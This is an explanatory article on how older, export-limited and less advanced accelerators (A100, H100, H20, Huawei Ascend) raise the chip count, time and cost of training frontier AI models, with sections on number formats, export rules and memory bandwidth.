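# The cost of training frontier AI models on older or weaker chips

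## Training clusters and the chips they are built from

Companies train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia now releases a faster generation roughly every year, but demand for the newest chips exceeds supply, and US export rules bar their sale to China. Many developers therefore train on chips that are at least a generation old, that the manufacturer deliberately slowed to meet an export limit, or that come from a less advanced factory. A weaker chip can do the same arithmetic, so in principle it can produce the same model, but the run takes more chips, electricity, money or time. How much more depends on which part of the chip is weak and how heavily training relies on that part.

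### What happens in a training run

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 TB of memory, while the largest memory on any Nvidia chip in late 2026 is 288 GB. Software therefore divides the model among many chips before training starts. The run then repeats one cycle:

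1. Each group of chips that together holds one copy of the model takes its own batch of text.
2. The chips multiply the batch through the parameters, layer by layer, to predict each next word or word fragment. One copy spans many chips, so they pass partial results to one another the whole time.
3. The chips work backwards from the errors in those predictions and compute how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error. The full list of these corrections is the gradient.
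4. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip adjusts its own share of the parameters, and the cycle starts again with new text.

A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more. Usually the update can't start until the average includes the slowest group's gradient, so one late chip can delay thousands of others.

### The parts that set the pace

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole package that a customer buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, divides the package into logic and memory. The logic dies hold the arithmetic units, which do the multiplications in steps 2 and 3. Their peak speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is the headline figure in product announcements. It depends on the number format, which sets how many bits store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8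 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed but makes the arithmetic less exact.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic and consists of stacks of memory dies with a very wide connection to the arithmetic units. Its capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to hold one copy of the model. Its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, determines how often the arithmetic units have to wait for data. The update in step 5 reads and writes every parameter but does very little arithmetic on each, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

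The links between chips come in two tiers. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links, so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's domain for its Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 chips, each of which can send and receive 900 GB/s in each direction, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips at 400 GB/s in each direction. Data leaving a domain travels over the scale-out network, where a chip in Nvidia's rack can send only 100 GB/s, a ninth of its rate within the rack. Training software therefore tries to keep the constant exchange of partial results in steps 2 and 3 inside a domain and to leave mostly the gradient exchange of step 4 for the slower network. This is harder when the domain is small or its links are slow.

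Electricity limits how many chips can run, rather than limiting any one step. A site also has to supply more power than the chips are rated for. Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) gives a maximum of about 14.3 kW for a server with eight 1,000-watt chips, or nearly 1.8 kW per chip, not including power for cooling the building.

### Older, cut-down and less advanced chips

Older chips are those that were once the best on sale, mainly Nvidia's A100 (2020) and its Hopper generation, the H100 (2022) and H200 (2024). Although Hopper is older than Blackwell, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both on the same 4 nm class of process, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so the two are equally fast at arithmetic, but it has six memory stacks instead of five and a newer type of memory. Older chips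 are slower than newer generations and also lack their lower-precision number formats. The A100 supports floating-point formats down to FP16, Hopper down to FP8, and Blackwell and its successor Rubin down to FP4.

A cut-down chip is a capable design that the manufacturer has slowed to fall under an export threshold. The H800 is an H100 with the same arithmetic speed but less than half the link bandwidth. The H20 has the same link bandwidth as the H100 and faster memory, but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed.

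Huawei's Ascend chips are behind because the factories available to Huawei pack transistors less densely. US controls keep the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. Epoch AI puts the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process that makes Rubin. SMIC also has lower yields. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of its 7 nm chips worked, against 90% at TSMC. Small dies are less likely to contain a defect, which probably explains why the two logic dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 chip, are roughly 400 mm² each, down from 665 mm² in the earlier 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC rather than SMIC.

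### The chips side by side

Published chip specifications follow different conventions for sparsity and link bandwidth, and mixing either can make a comparison wrong by a factor of two. Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, which doubles its advertised speed when half the numbers in a fixed pattern are zeros. Ordinary training of large models does not get this doubling. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for FP8, with a footnote that the dense speed, without sparsity, is half that. Compared with the listed figure, the B200's dense speed of 4,500 TFLOP/s looks only 14% faster, but the B200 is actually 2.3 times as fast. For links, Nvidia and Huawei usually add both directions together, so Nvidia's "1.8 TB/s" for Blackwell means 0.9 TB/s in each direction.

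The speeds below leave out sparsity, and the link figures count one direction only. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Kind | Chip | Year | FP16 (PFLOP/s) | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link, one way (TB/s) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | none | 40 or 80 | 1.5 or 2.0 | 0.30 | 400 |
| Older | H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 700 |
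| Older | H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 700 |
| Cut-down | H800 | 2023 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.20 | 700 |
| Cut-down | H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 400 |
| Less advanced process | Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | none | 64 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 400 |
| Less advanced process | Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.75 | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 | 700 |
| Less advanced process | Ascend 950PR | 2026 | not given | 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | not given |
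| Less advanced process | Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | not given | 1.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | not given |
| Leading-edge | B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 192 | 8.0 | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| Leading-edge | B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.90 | 1,200 |
| Leading-edge | Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1,800 or 2,300 (reported) |

Most of the Nvidia rows come from Nvidia's datasheets and product pages, and much of the rest comes from Blablová and Rahman. The H800 and H20 rows use commonly reported figures rather than datasheet values.

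Several cells hide a disagreement:

- **Rubin.** Nvidia's current product page lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3 TB/s of links in both directions together. Earlier announcements promised 22 and 3.6, and Epoch AI's comparisons still use those. The only figures for Rubin's power come from a wiki, AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and deserve little weight.
- **B300.** Blablová and Rahman list 2.5 PFLOP/s in FP16. Nvidia's totals for eight-chip boards are the same for the B300 as for the B200, which makes it 2.25.
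- **Ascend 910B.** Blablová and Rahman give it 32 GB of memory, which seems to describe a smaller version of the chip.
- **Ascend 910C.** They also give it 540 GB/s of links in both directions, where Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* has 784. The higher number fits a remark by Eric Xu of Huawei, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), that the 950's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times what the 910C has.
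- **Ascend 950DT.** Xu announced it with 144 GB. Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 carry 96 GB, because HBM is so scarce in China.

No chip in the table is weak on every measure. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth and more than twice the link bandwidth. The H20 does very little arithmetic for a chip with such fast memory. Analysts often rate chips in H100-equivalents, which give peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of one H100's. This measure counts the H800 as a full H100 although its links are much slower. The speed gap between chips also depends on the number format. Rubin is four times as fast as an H100 in FP16 and almost nine times as fast in FP8, so a developer who can train in FP8 loses far more by being limited to old chips than one who still needs FP16.

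### Why developers use them

Developers still train frontier models on older chips partly because those chips are already installed. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters used mainly Nvidia's Hopper chips. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. For the H100, a Hopper chip, that period ends around the end of 2026.

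Chinese developers train on weaker chips mostly because of US export law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and it tightened the limits a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 limits applied to chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the H800. The 2023 version dropped the link test, so Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed instead and sold the H20. A January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, then opened a path for the H200. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with total processing performance (peak speed in TFLOP/s times the number of bits) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800 and the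 B200's is 36,000. Exporters can sell China at most half of what they ship to US customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips.

As of late November 2026, almost no H200s are reaching China through legal sales. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, she did not elaborate on why. Two days later, another US rule restricted rented computing. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced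 Chips* (2026), exporters need a license for advanced chips bound for any data center, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

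### How long a run takes

One identity ties the parts of a cluster to the length of a run:

**time = work ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)**

A training run's work is the total number of operations it needs, and its utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that it achieves. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs a cluster that sustains about 5.8×10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the cluster needs a peak speed of about 1.45×10^20 FLOP/s, or about 73,000 H100s working in FP8.

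The identity is true by definition, because utilization is the fraction that makes the two sides equal. It can be used for prediction only when one knows what determines utilization on a given cluster, including the memory, links, failures and software. The calculation must also use one number format throughout. An H100 run at 40% of the chip's FP8 peak is at 80% of its FP16 peak, and published utilization figures do not always state which peak they use.

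The number of chips also affects utilization. A developer with slow chips can buy more of them, but more chips exchange more data, and Epoch AI notes that in clusters with tens of thousands of chips this leaves the arithmetic units idle more of the time. On paper, a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in FP8. If the larger H100 cluster reaches only 30% utilization and the B200 cluster reaches 40%, the developer needs about three H100s to match each B200.

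## Arithmetic speed and the number of chips needed

### The chip-count formula

Rearranging the identity for the length of a run gives the number of chips it needs:

**N = C ÷ (P × u × t)**

C is the work in FLOP, P is one chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilization and t is the length of the run in seconds. The chip counts below are for the earlier example of a run that takes 5×10^26 FLOP and lasts 100 days at 40% utilization. An A100 has an FP16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s, so at 40% utilization it does about 1.08×10^21 operations in 100 days, and the run needs about 464,000 A100s. A B200 does about seven times as much in the same time, so the run needs about 64,000 B200s.

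The last two columns of the table assume that every chip with FP8 uses it and that the others stay in FP16.

| Chip | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Chips needed, FP16 | Chips per B200, FP16 | FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | Chips needed, FP8 where possible | Chips per B200 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 978,000 | 15.2 | 296 | 489,000 | 15.2 |
| A100 | 312 | 464,000 | 7.2 | none | 464,000 | 14.4 |
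| Ascend 910B | 376 | 385,000 | 6.0 | none | 385,000 | 12.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 192,000 | 3.0 | none | 192,000 | 6.0 |
| H100 or H800 | 989 | 146,000 | 2.3 | 1,979 | 73,000 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 950 | not given | not given | not given | 1,000 | 145,000 | 4.5 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 64,000 | 1 | 4,500 | 32,000 | 1 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 36,000 | 0.6 | 17,500 | 8,300 | 0.3 |

Published sources agree closely on most of these peaks, but not on Blackwell's, because Nvidia sells it in two versions. The Institute for Progress gives 5 PFLOP/s in FP8 for the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks and the equivalent of 4.5 for those in eight-chip servers. The rack version is about 11% faster, which probably explains the higher B300 speed that Blablová and Rahman list. With rack chips, the reference run needs about 58,000 Blackwells instead of 64,000.

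The penalty in chips is the number of weaker chips needed divided by the number of leading-edge chips needed. C and t cancel, leaving the ratio of the chips' peak speeds times the ratio of their utilizations. A model that takes twice as much work needs twice as many chips of either kind, so the A100's penalty against the B200 stays at 7.2.

A developer can also accept a longer run instead of buying more chips. With 50,000 H100s in FP16, the reference run takes 293 days. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would grow about 3.6-fold in those 293 days.

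### The largest runs of 2026

In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as the reference run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about twice as much, nearly 10^27 operations, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days.

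If 100,000 chips did 10^27 operations in that time, each one sustained roughly 1.0 to 1.3 PFLOP/s, which is 40 to 50% of a rack Blackwell's FP16 peak but only 19 to 26% of its FP8 peak. The reference run's 40% is therefore a plausible assumption for a well-run cluster of new chips, as long as it is measured against the FP16 peak.

A run of Astra's size would need twice as many chips as the table lists, about 930,000 A100s or 290,000 H100s in FP16. Huang expects the next OpenAI model to use 400,000 chips. If those are rack Blackwells, matching their FP16 speed would take 3.2 million A100s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 (Blablová and Rahman), about half the number the much smaller reference run would need.

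### What a number format changes

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. One bit stores the sign, a few bits store the exponent, and the rest store the digits. The exponent sets how large the number is. With fewer digit bits, the numbers a format can represent lie farther apart. Most large models have been trained in BF16, a 16-bit format that Nvidia's chips process at the same speed as standard FP16, so the FP16 counts above apply to it too.

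Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) lists the speed of the rack version of the B300 in three formats. MXFP8 and NVFP4 are the versions of FP8 and FP4 that Blackwell is designed for.

| Format | Bits per number | Values it has from 1 up to just below 2 | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 128 | 2.5 |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 8 | 5 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2 (1 and 1.5) | 15 |

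As a rule of thumb, halving the bits in each number doubles a chip's arithmetic speed. The same wiring can carry twice as many numbers to the arithmetic units, and a multiplier for shorter numbers takes up much less silicon, so at least two FP8 units fit in the space of one FP16 unit. The actual speedup depends on how much silicon designers give each format. On the B300, NVFP4 runs three times as fast as FP8, and on Rubin, FP8 runs more than four times as fast as FP16.

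The number of bits per value isn't whole because each small block of numbers shares a scale, a multiplier that fits the format's few values to the block's range. FP4 would be nearly useless without it. Its non-negative values, according to Nvidia, are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Suppose the largest number in a block is 60 and the rest are around 1. A scale of 10 lets the format represent 60, but the smallest positive value becomes 5, so the numbers around 1 are rounded to 0.

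Training can still work with a lot of rounding if the errors cancel out. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, averages over many words, so random errors shrink while consistent ones build up. If a format has only 3 and 4 available, rounding 3.2 to the nearest value always gives 3, an error of 0.2 in the same direction. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with 80% probability and 4 with 20% probability, so the average stays at 3.2.

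Developers also don't use the low-precision format for everything. Nvidia's published recipe for 4-bit training uses NVFP4 only for multiplications in the feed-forward layers, which do most of the arithmetic. The attention layers, where the model weighs earlier words against one another, stay in higher precision because their calculations amplify rounding errors exponentially. The chip produces the result of each multiplication in BF16, and a master copy of the parameters stays in a 32-bit format.

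### The penalty with and without FP8

The A100, the Ascend 910B and the Ascend 910C have no FP8 arithmetic units. The Institute for Progress treats the 910C as an 8-bit chip in its comparison with Hopper, but Xu presented FP8 as an addition in the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI also counts the 910C as having no native FP8. An H100 is 1.3 times as fast as a 910C if both use FP16, and 2.6 times as fast if the H100 uses FP8 while the 910C stays in FP16.

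Switching from FP16 to FP8 halves the number of B200s needed, from 64,000 to 32,000, provided utilization stays at 40% of the new, higher peak. The A100 doesn't support FP8, so the number of A100s needed to replace each B200 rises from about 7 to about 14.

In practice the penalty probably rises less than that, because the parts of the run that stay in higher precision don't speed up. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* (2026) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on B200s in BF16, two kinds of FP8, and NVFP4. The low-precision runs were up to about 1.6 times as fast as BF16 and produced models of nearly the same quality. In theory, FP8 should have been twice as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 four times as fast. With a 1.6-fold speedup, the A100's penalty would be about 11.5.

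The penalty a developer faces depends on the number format its competitors train in. The Institute for Progress found in December 2025 that 8-bit training was still in early adoption and that most models had been trained in 16-bit formats. Against a competitor that still trains in FP16, the A100's penalty remains a factor of about 7.

### Training in FP4

If FP4 training ran at peak speed, the A100's penalty against the B200 would double again, to a factor of about 29, and the H100's number formats would put it at a disadvantage for the first time. Hopper chips such as the H100 can store parameters in 4 bits to save memory, but they have to convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

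At the end of 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no flagship model that had been trained in FP4. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used 4-bit numbers for part of the calculation, but the other part needed higher precision, so the training could not use Blackwell's FP4 units. Google and Anthropic relied mainly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which did not support 4-bit training. The best evidence for FP4 training was *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), in which Nvidia's method matched FP8 on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

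Nvidia went much further in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), training a 550-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To measure the damage from rounding, it copied the model at three points in the run, switched each copy entirely to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 run's prediction error was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. Nvidia still kept the model's attention calculations, the last 16 of its 108 layers and several other parts in higher precision.

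Nemotron 3 Ultra has many parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, so its pretraining took relatively little computing. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, roughly a 75th of the reference run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) also reports experiments only on models up to medium scale, and leaves open whether the same recipes work in larger production runs.

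The speed gains are less certain than the accuracy. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips (the B300 generation) using NVFP4 finished a standard training benchmark 1.9 times as fast as 512 earlier Blackwell chips. Some of that gain may come from better software and faster networking rather than from the format. Thinking Machines Lab reports a much smaller gain from real training. It pretrained its Inkling 2 Small model with NVFP4 in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and FP8 in the backward pass. This was 8% faster than using FP8 throughout.

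The small 8% gain is not very surprising, because each layer needs three big multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the run used FP4 only for the forward one, and only in some layers. If FP4 made those multiplications three times as fast, an 8% gain implies that they would have taken only about 11% of the run's time without it. A gain of that size raises the A100's penalty from 14.4 to about 15.6, far short of 29.

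As of late 2026, developers have shown that 4-bit pretraining works on models of several hundred billion parameters. Public evidence does not show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has trained a flagship model this way. The chip counts are also not enough to tell whether Astra was trained this way, because a Blackwell can easily reach 1.0 to 1.3 PFLOP/s in any of the three formats.

### Why weaker chips are slower

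Nvidia's B200 does arithmetic 2.3 times as fast as its H100. Both chips are made on the same class of process, but the B200 has two logic dies and the H100 has one, so most of the gain comes from the second die.

Huawei's Ascend 950 has less silicon area and lower transistor density than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 950's two logic dies total about 800 mm², while Blackwell's two dies are each close to the manufacturing limit of about 850 mm². The B300, a Blackwell chip, is 4.5 times as fast as the 950 in FP8. Its larger area accounts for a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of a little over two comes from denser transistors, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units.

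Larger dies would help, but defects make them expensive. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same density of defects. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of 665 mm² dies like the 910C's would work, and 35% of 400 mm² dies like the 950's. Manufacturers rescue some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part, so real losses are smaller.

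The other way to add silicon is to put more dies in each package. Epoch AI expects that Huawei will have to get most of its planned gains through 2028 from larger dies and packages, because SMIC's next process increases density by only about 20%. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and putting denser dies in them.

### How far Huawei's chips are behind

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, interpret this as a lag of about four years, since the H100 began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

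The ratios for the H100 and the B300 use different number formats. The H100 ratio is for FP8, in which the 950 does 1 PFLOP/s. The B300 ratio is for FP4, in which the 950 does 2 PFLOP/s and the B300 does 13.5. In FP8 the B300 is only 4.5 times as fast as the 950, which is the better guide for a developer who trains in FP8. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 in either format, with 35 PFLOP/s to the 950's 2 in FP4 and 17.5 to 1 in FP8.

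Huawei's FP4 may also speed up training less than its peak suggests. The 950 supports MXFP4, an industry format in which each group of 32 numbers shares a scale. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and a finer scale. Nvidia reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 36% more tokens in MXFP4 to reach the same final error. Nvidia has an interest in that comparison, but if it holds, the extra tokens would cancel about half of the speed the 950 gains by moving from FP8 to FP4. Huawei plans a more precise 4-bit format of its own for the Ascend 960.

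The 2027 forecast depends on which Huawei chip is on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Huawei now plans to sell the 960DT in early 2027 with 4 PFLOP/s in FP4, and the 960PR later that year with 8. If it ships them on time, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT in FP4 and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR. In FP8, however, both chips do 2 PFLOP/s, so Rubin will be about nine times as fast as either. For the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, Huawei has cut the FP8 target from the 4 PFLOP/s Xu had promised to 3.6 and raised the FP4 target from 8 to 14. Much of the catching up on Huawei's roadmap is therefore in FP4, which few developers yet use for training.

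### What a peak-speed ratio leaves out

The counts above assume 40% utilization for every chip. Epoch AI notes that peak speed doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software quality, and expects Huawei's chips to lag further in practice than their peak speeds suggest. Failures also disrupt training more when a run needs several times as many chips.

Even a chip working alone runs below its peak speed. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which an H100 reached 700 to 750 TFLOP/s in BF16, 70 to 75% of its peak, on the multiplications that make up most of a training run. They also cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They apply that 60% to the H100's peak and get 593 TFLOP/s, nearly 80% of the 910C's own peak. But if DeepSeek measured both chips, the 60% should apply to the speed the H100 actually reached.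 The 910C would then reach 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, less than 60% of its peak, and it would take about 1.7 of them to replace an H100 in FP16, compared with 1.3 based on peak speeds.

For a while after a new chip comes out, peak speed can also mislead, either for or against the older chip. In July 2026 Nvidia trained a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, on 256 rack-version B300s and measured 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip. Its earlier result on the previous rack generation was 606 TFLOP/s, although the two generations have the same FP8 peak. Software alone made the newer racks 1.5 times as fast within six months. A developer who compared an H100 cluster with the first Blackwell results would have seen a much smaller advantage for Blackwell than one who used the later results.

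## Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

Chips run below their peak speed partly because of memory. Memory capacity determines how many chips have to share one copy of the model, and memory bandwidth determines how long the arithmetic units wait for data. Older and weaker chips are often less far behind on memory than on arithmetic, so on steps limited by memory, their disadvantage can be much smaller than the gap in peak speed.

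### Holding a trillion parameters

During training, a chip stores much more than the parameters. It also stores their gradients and usually two running averages per parameter, which the optimizer uses to turn gradients into updates. Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, stay in memory until the backward pass has used them.

If every number takes 16 bits, the total before activations is 8 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 4 for the two running averages. Many runs keep the averages and a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, which raises the total to 16 bytes: 2 for the working parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore takes 8 to 16 TB before activations. The last row below assumes that activations and working space take up 30% of each chip's memory, but the real share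 depends on how much text each chip processes at once.

| What memory holds | Chips with 80 GB (H100) | Chips with 192 GB (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes per parameter, no activations | 100 | 42 |
| 16 bytes per parameter, no activations | 200 | 84 |
| 16 bytes per parameter, 30% of memory for activations | 286 | 120 |

The reference run needs about 73,000 H100s in FP8, enough to hold about 255 copies of this model. Memory capacity therefore determines how many chips each copy is split across, not the size of the cluster. A copy on 286 H100s spans 36 eight-chip servers, while one on 120 B200s fits in two 72-chip racks, so more of the H100s' traffic crosses the slower scale-out network.

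Weaker chips usually have plenty of memory relative to their speed. For each PFLOP/s of FP8 speed, an H100 has 40 GB and a B200 has 43 GB, while an Ascend 950PR has 128 GB and an H20 has 324 GB. The newest chips are the most likely to run short of memory relative to their speed, and Rubin has only 16 GB per PFLOP/s.

### Saving memory

Activation recomputation lets developers fit a model on fewer chips by doing extra arithmetic. The chips store only a few activations, such as the input to each layer, and discard the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, they repeat that layer's forward pass to recover the missing activations. Full recomputation adds a fourth large multiplication to each layer's usual three, so it increases the arithmetic by at most about a third. Software can reduce this by recomputing only the activations that use a lot of memory but take little arithmetic to recompute.

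Full recomputation saves memory by doing more arithmetic, which makes it a poor choice for the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic and abundant memory. It would raise the number of H20s in the reference run from 489,000 to about 650,000 in FP8.

Gradient accumulation saves memory without extra arithmetic. The chips split a batch into slices, process them one after another and add up the gradients before updating the parameters, so they store activations for only one slice at a time. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes the technique as common among developers who lack chips with large memories. However, smaller slices lead to smaller matrix multiplications, which use memory bandwidth less efficiently.

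A third option is offloading, which moves data to the server's ordinary memory. The master copy and the running averages take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and the chips need them only for the update. Without them, 72 H100s could hold the trillion-parameter model instead of 286. But each chip would then have to fetch about 167 GB for every update and send it back. An H100 usually connects to its server's memory over PCIe 5.0 at 64 GB/s in each direction, about a fiftieth of its HBM bandwidth, so the transfer would take about 2.6 seconds each way. If the reference run makes 500,000 updates in 100 days, each cycle lasts about 17 seconds. Offloading would lengthen it by 15% or more if the chips sat idle during the transfer, and by less if they did other work at the same time.

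These costs follow from counting operations and bytes. Real software can do better by being selective, or worse if it schedules the transfers badly.

### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the effect of bandwidth with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare chips:

**achieved speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

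Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a step does for each byte it moves to or from memory. If a step does 100 operations per byte on a chip with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, it can run at 200 TFLOP/s at most, however fast the arithmetic units are. A chip's break-even point, in operations per byte, is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits steps below that point, and arithmetic speed limits steps above it.

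The last two columns of the table show how many chips it takes to match one B200. This number depends on the ratio of peak speeds when arithmetic is the limit. If bandwidth is the limit and both chips move the same data, it depends only on the ratio of bandwidths.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even, FP16 (FLOP/byte) | Break-even, FP8 (FLOP/byte) | Chips per B200, arithmetic-limited (FP8 where possible) | Chips per B200, bandwidth-limited |
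|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2.0 | 156 | none | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| H20 | 4.0 | 37 | 74 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 235 | none | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | about 125 | 250 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | about 310 | 625 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 281 | 563 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

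The FP16 values for the Ascend 950 assume half its FP8 speed, close to the ratio Huawei lists for a server with eight 950DTs. Each chip in that server has 96 GB of memory instead of the 144 GB Huawei announced, and runs at about 0.8 PFLOP/s in FP8 instead of 1. Its bandwidth is still 4 TB/s, so its break-even point in FP8 is about 200 operations per byte.

Published values for the other chips agree with the table. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives 153 FLOP per byte for the A100 and 295 for the H100 in FP16. *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives 379 TFLOP/s and 1.6 TB/s for each of the 910C's two dies, which works out to 237 FLOP per byte.

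From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic improved faster than memory, so the newer chip needs more operations per byte to be fully used. *Compression Trinity* (2026) argues that this trend holds for newer chips generally, but in FP16 this break-even point has since fallen from 295 operations per byte on the H100 to 208 on Rubin. Any increase now comes from shorter number formats. An older chip isn't necessarily worse balanced than a new one. The A100, for example, trails the B200 by much more in arithmetic than in bandwidth.

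### Which training steps wait for memory

Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of pretraining, reuse each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. In FP16, which uses two bytes per number, that is n/3 operations per byte. For n = 4,096, the ratio is about 1,365, well above every FP16 break-even point in the table. For n = 512, it is only 171, so memory bandwidth would limit the H100 but not the H20. The formula assumes that each number crosses the memory connection only once, but real chips have limited on-chip storage and sometimes fetch the same number again.

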